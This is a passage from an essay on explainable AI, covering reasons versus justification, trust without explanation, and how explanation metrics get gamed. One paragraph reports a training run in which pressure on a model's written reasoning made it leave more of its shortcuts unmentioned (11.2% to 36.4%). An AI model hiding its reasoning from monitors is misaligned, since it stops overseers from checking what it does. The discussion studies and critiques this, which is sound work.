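It is less clear what kind of reasons people can claim. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish motivating reasons, which led someone to act, from normative reasons, which would justify the action. They argue that explanations computed after the fact are presented as motivating reasons but supply at most normative ones, and that justification is what matters morally. For example, the lender's points table shows exactly how the model reached a refusal, but not why a recent job change should count for 2 points, or at all.

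Babic and colleagues argue that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and regulators, although scientists do not fully understand how it relieves pain. An appeal judge checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover that judge's true motives. If a simple algorithm for allocating donated organs reduced a patient's chances because the patient drove a red sports car, understanding the algorithm would make people trust it less. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

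The sports-car example also supports the opposite view. People lose trust in that algorithm because a faithful account of it reveals the arbitrary rule. Without that account, someone could have found the rule only by thinking to compare patients by the cars they drove. The appeal court comparison is also uncomfortable, since a bank that refused an applicant because of race could cite low income instead, and the stated reason might be sound. Babic and colleagues could answer that their test covers how a system distributes benefits and harms among everyone, so the bank's overall pattern of approvals would fail it. That would protect applicants as a group, but the bank would still have given the individual a false explanation of the refusal.

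*When is explainable AI useful?* (2025) goes further, claiming that the explanations current methods offer are never ethically useful. This is too strong, because a method that correctly showed that a lender was using race would give applicants and regulators a good reason to object. They would still need the justification that Babic and colleagues ask for to know what the lender ought to use instead.

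### When a measure becomes the target

Nobody can observe the quality of an explanation directly, so designers use scores that usually correlate with it. Selecting or training explanations for high scores may break that correlation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the share stayed about the same.

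Expected utility has the same problem when researchers estimate it from a test. If the adviser is right 60% of the time on her own and the AI is right 80% of the time, the simplest way for a designer to raise her score is to make the AI's explanations more persuasive. She would score 80% on the test if she always followed the AI. But if the AI's accuracy later fell to 40% and she kept following it, she would be right less often than she would be without any help.

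Ratings of the text are even easier to improve without improving anything else. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied short narratives that language models write to explain forecasts of a household's electricity use. Narratives of this kind had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and comprehensibility, but they did not improve accuracy on any of the study's five tasks. In one task, judges had to say how large the forecast's error was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the data alone and 39.2% with the data and a narrative, which is not a significant difference.

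A placebo test suggested that the presence of text, whatever its content, made the judges more confident. On inputs unlike the training data, where an adviser would most need a warning, the narratives made the judges worse at flagging unreliable forecasts. The judges were the same two language models that had written the narratives, so the experiment does not show that people would react the same way.

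Evaluators can make this kind of gaming harder by varying the AI's accuracy between tests, recording separately how often people accept right and wrong answers, and checking faithfulness by a method that does not rely on readers. But designers can also exploit weaknesses in these measures by training explanations to score well on them. At least one test therefore has to stay out of training and selection, and evaluators need to replace it once designers have learned how to pass it.
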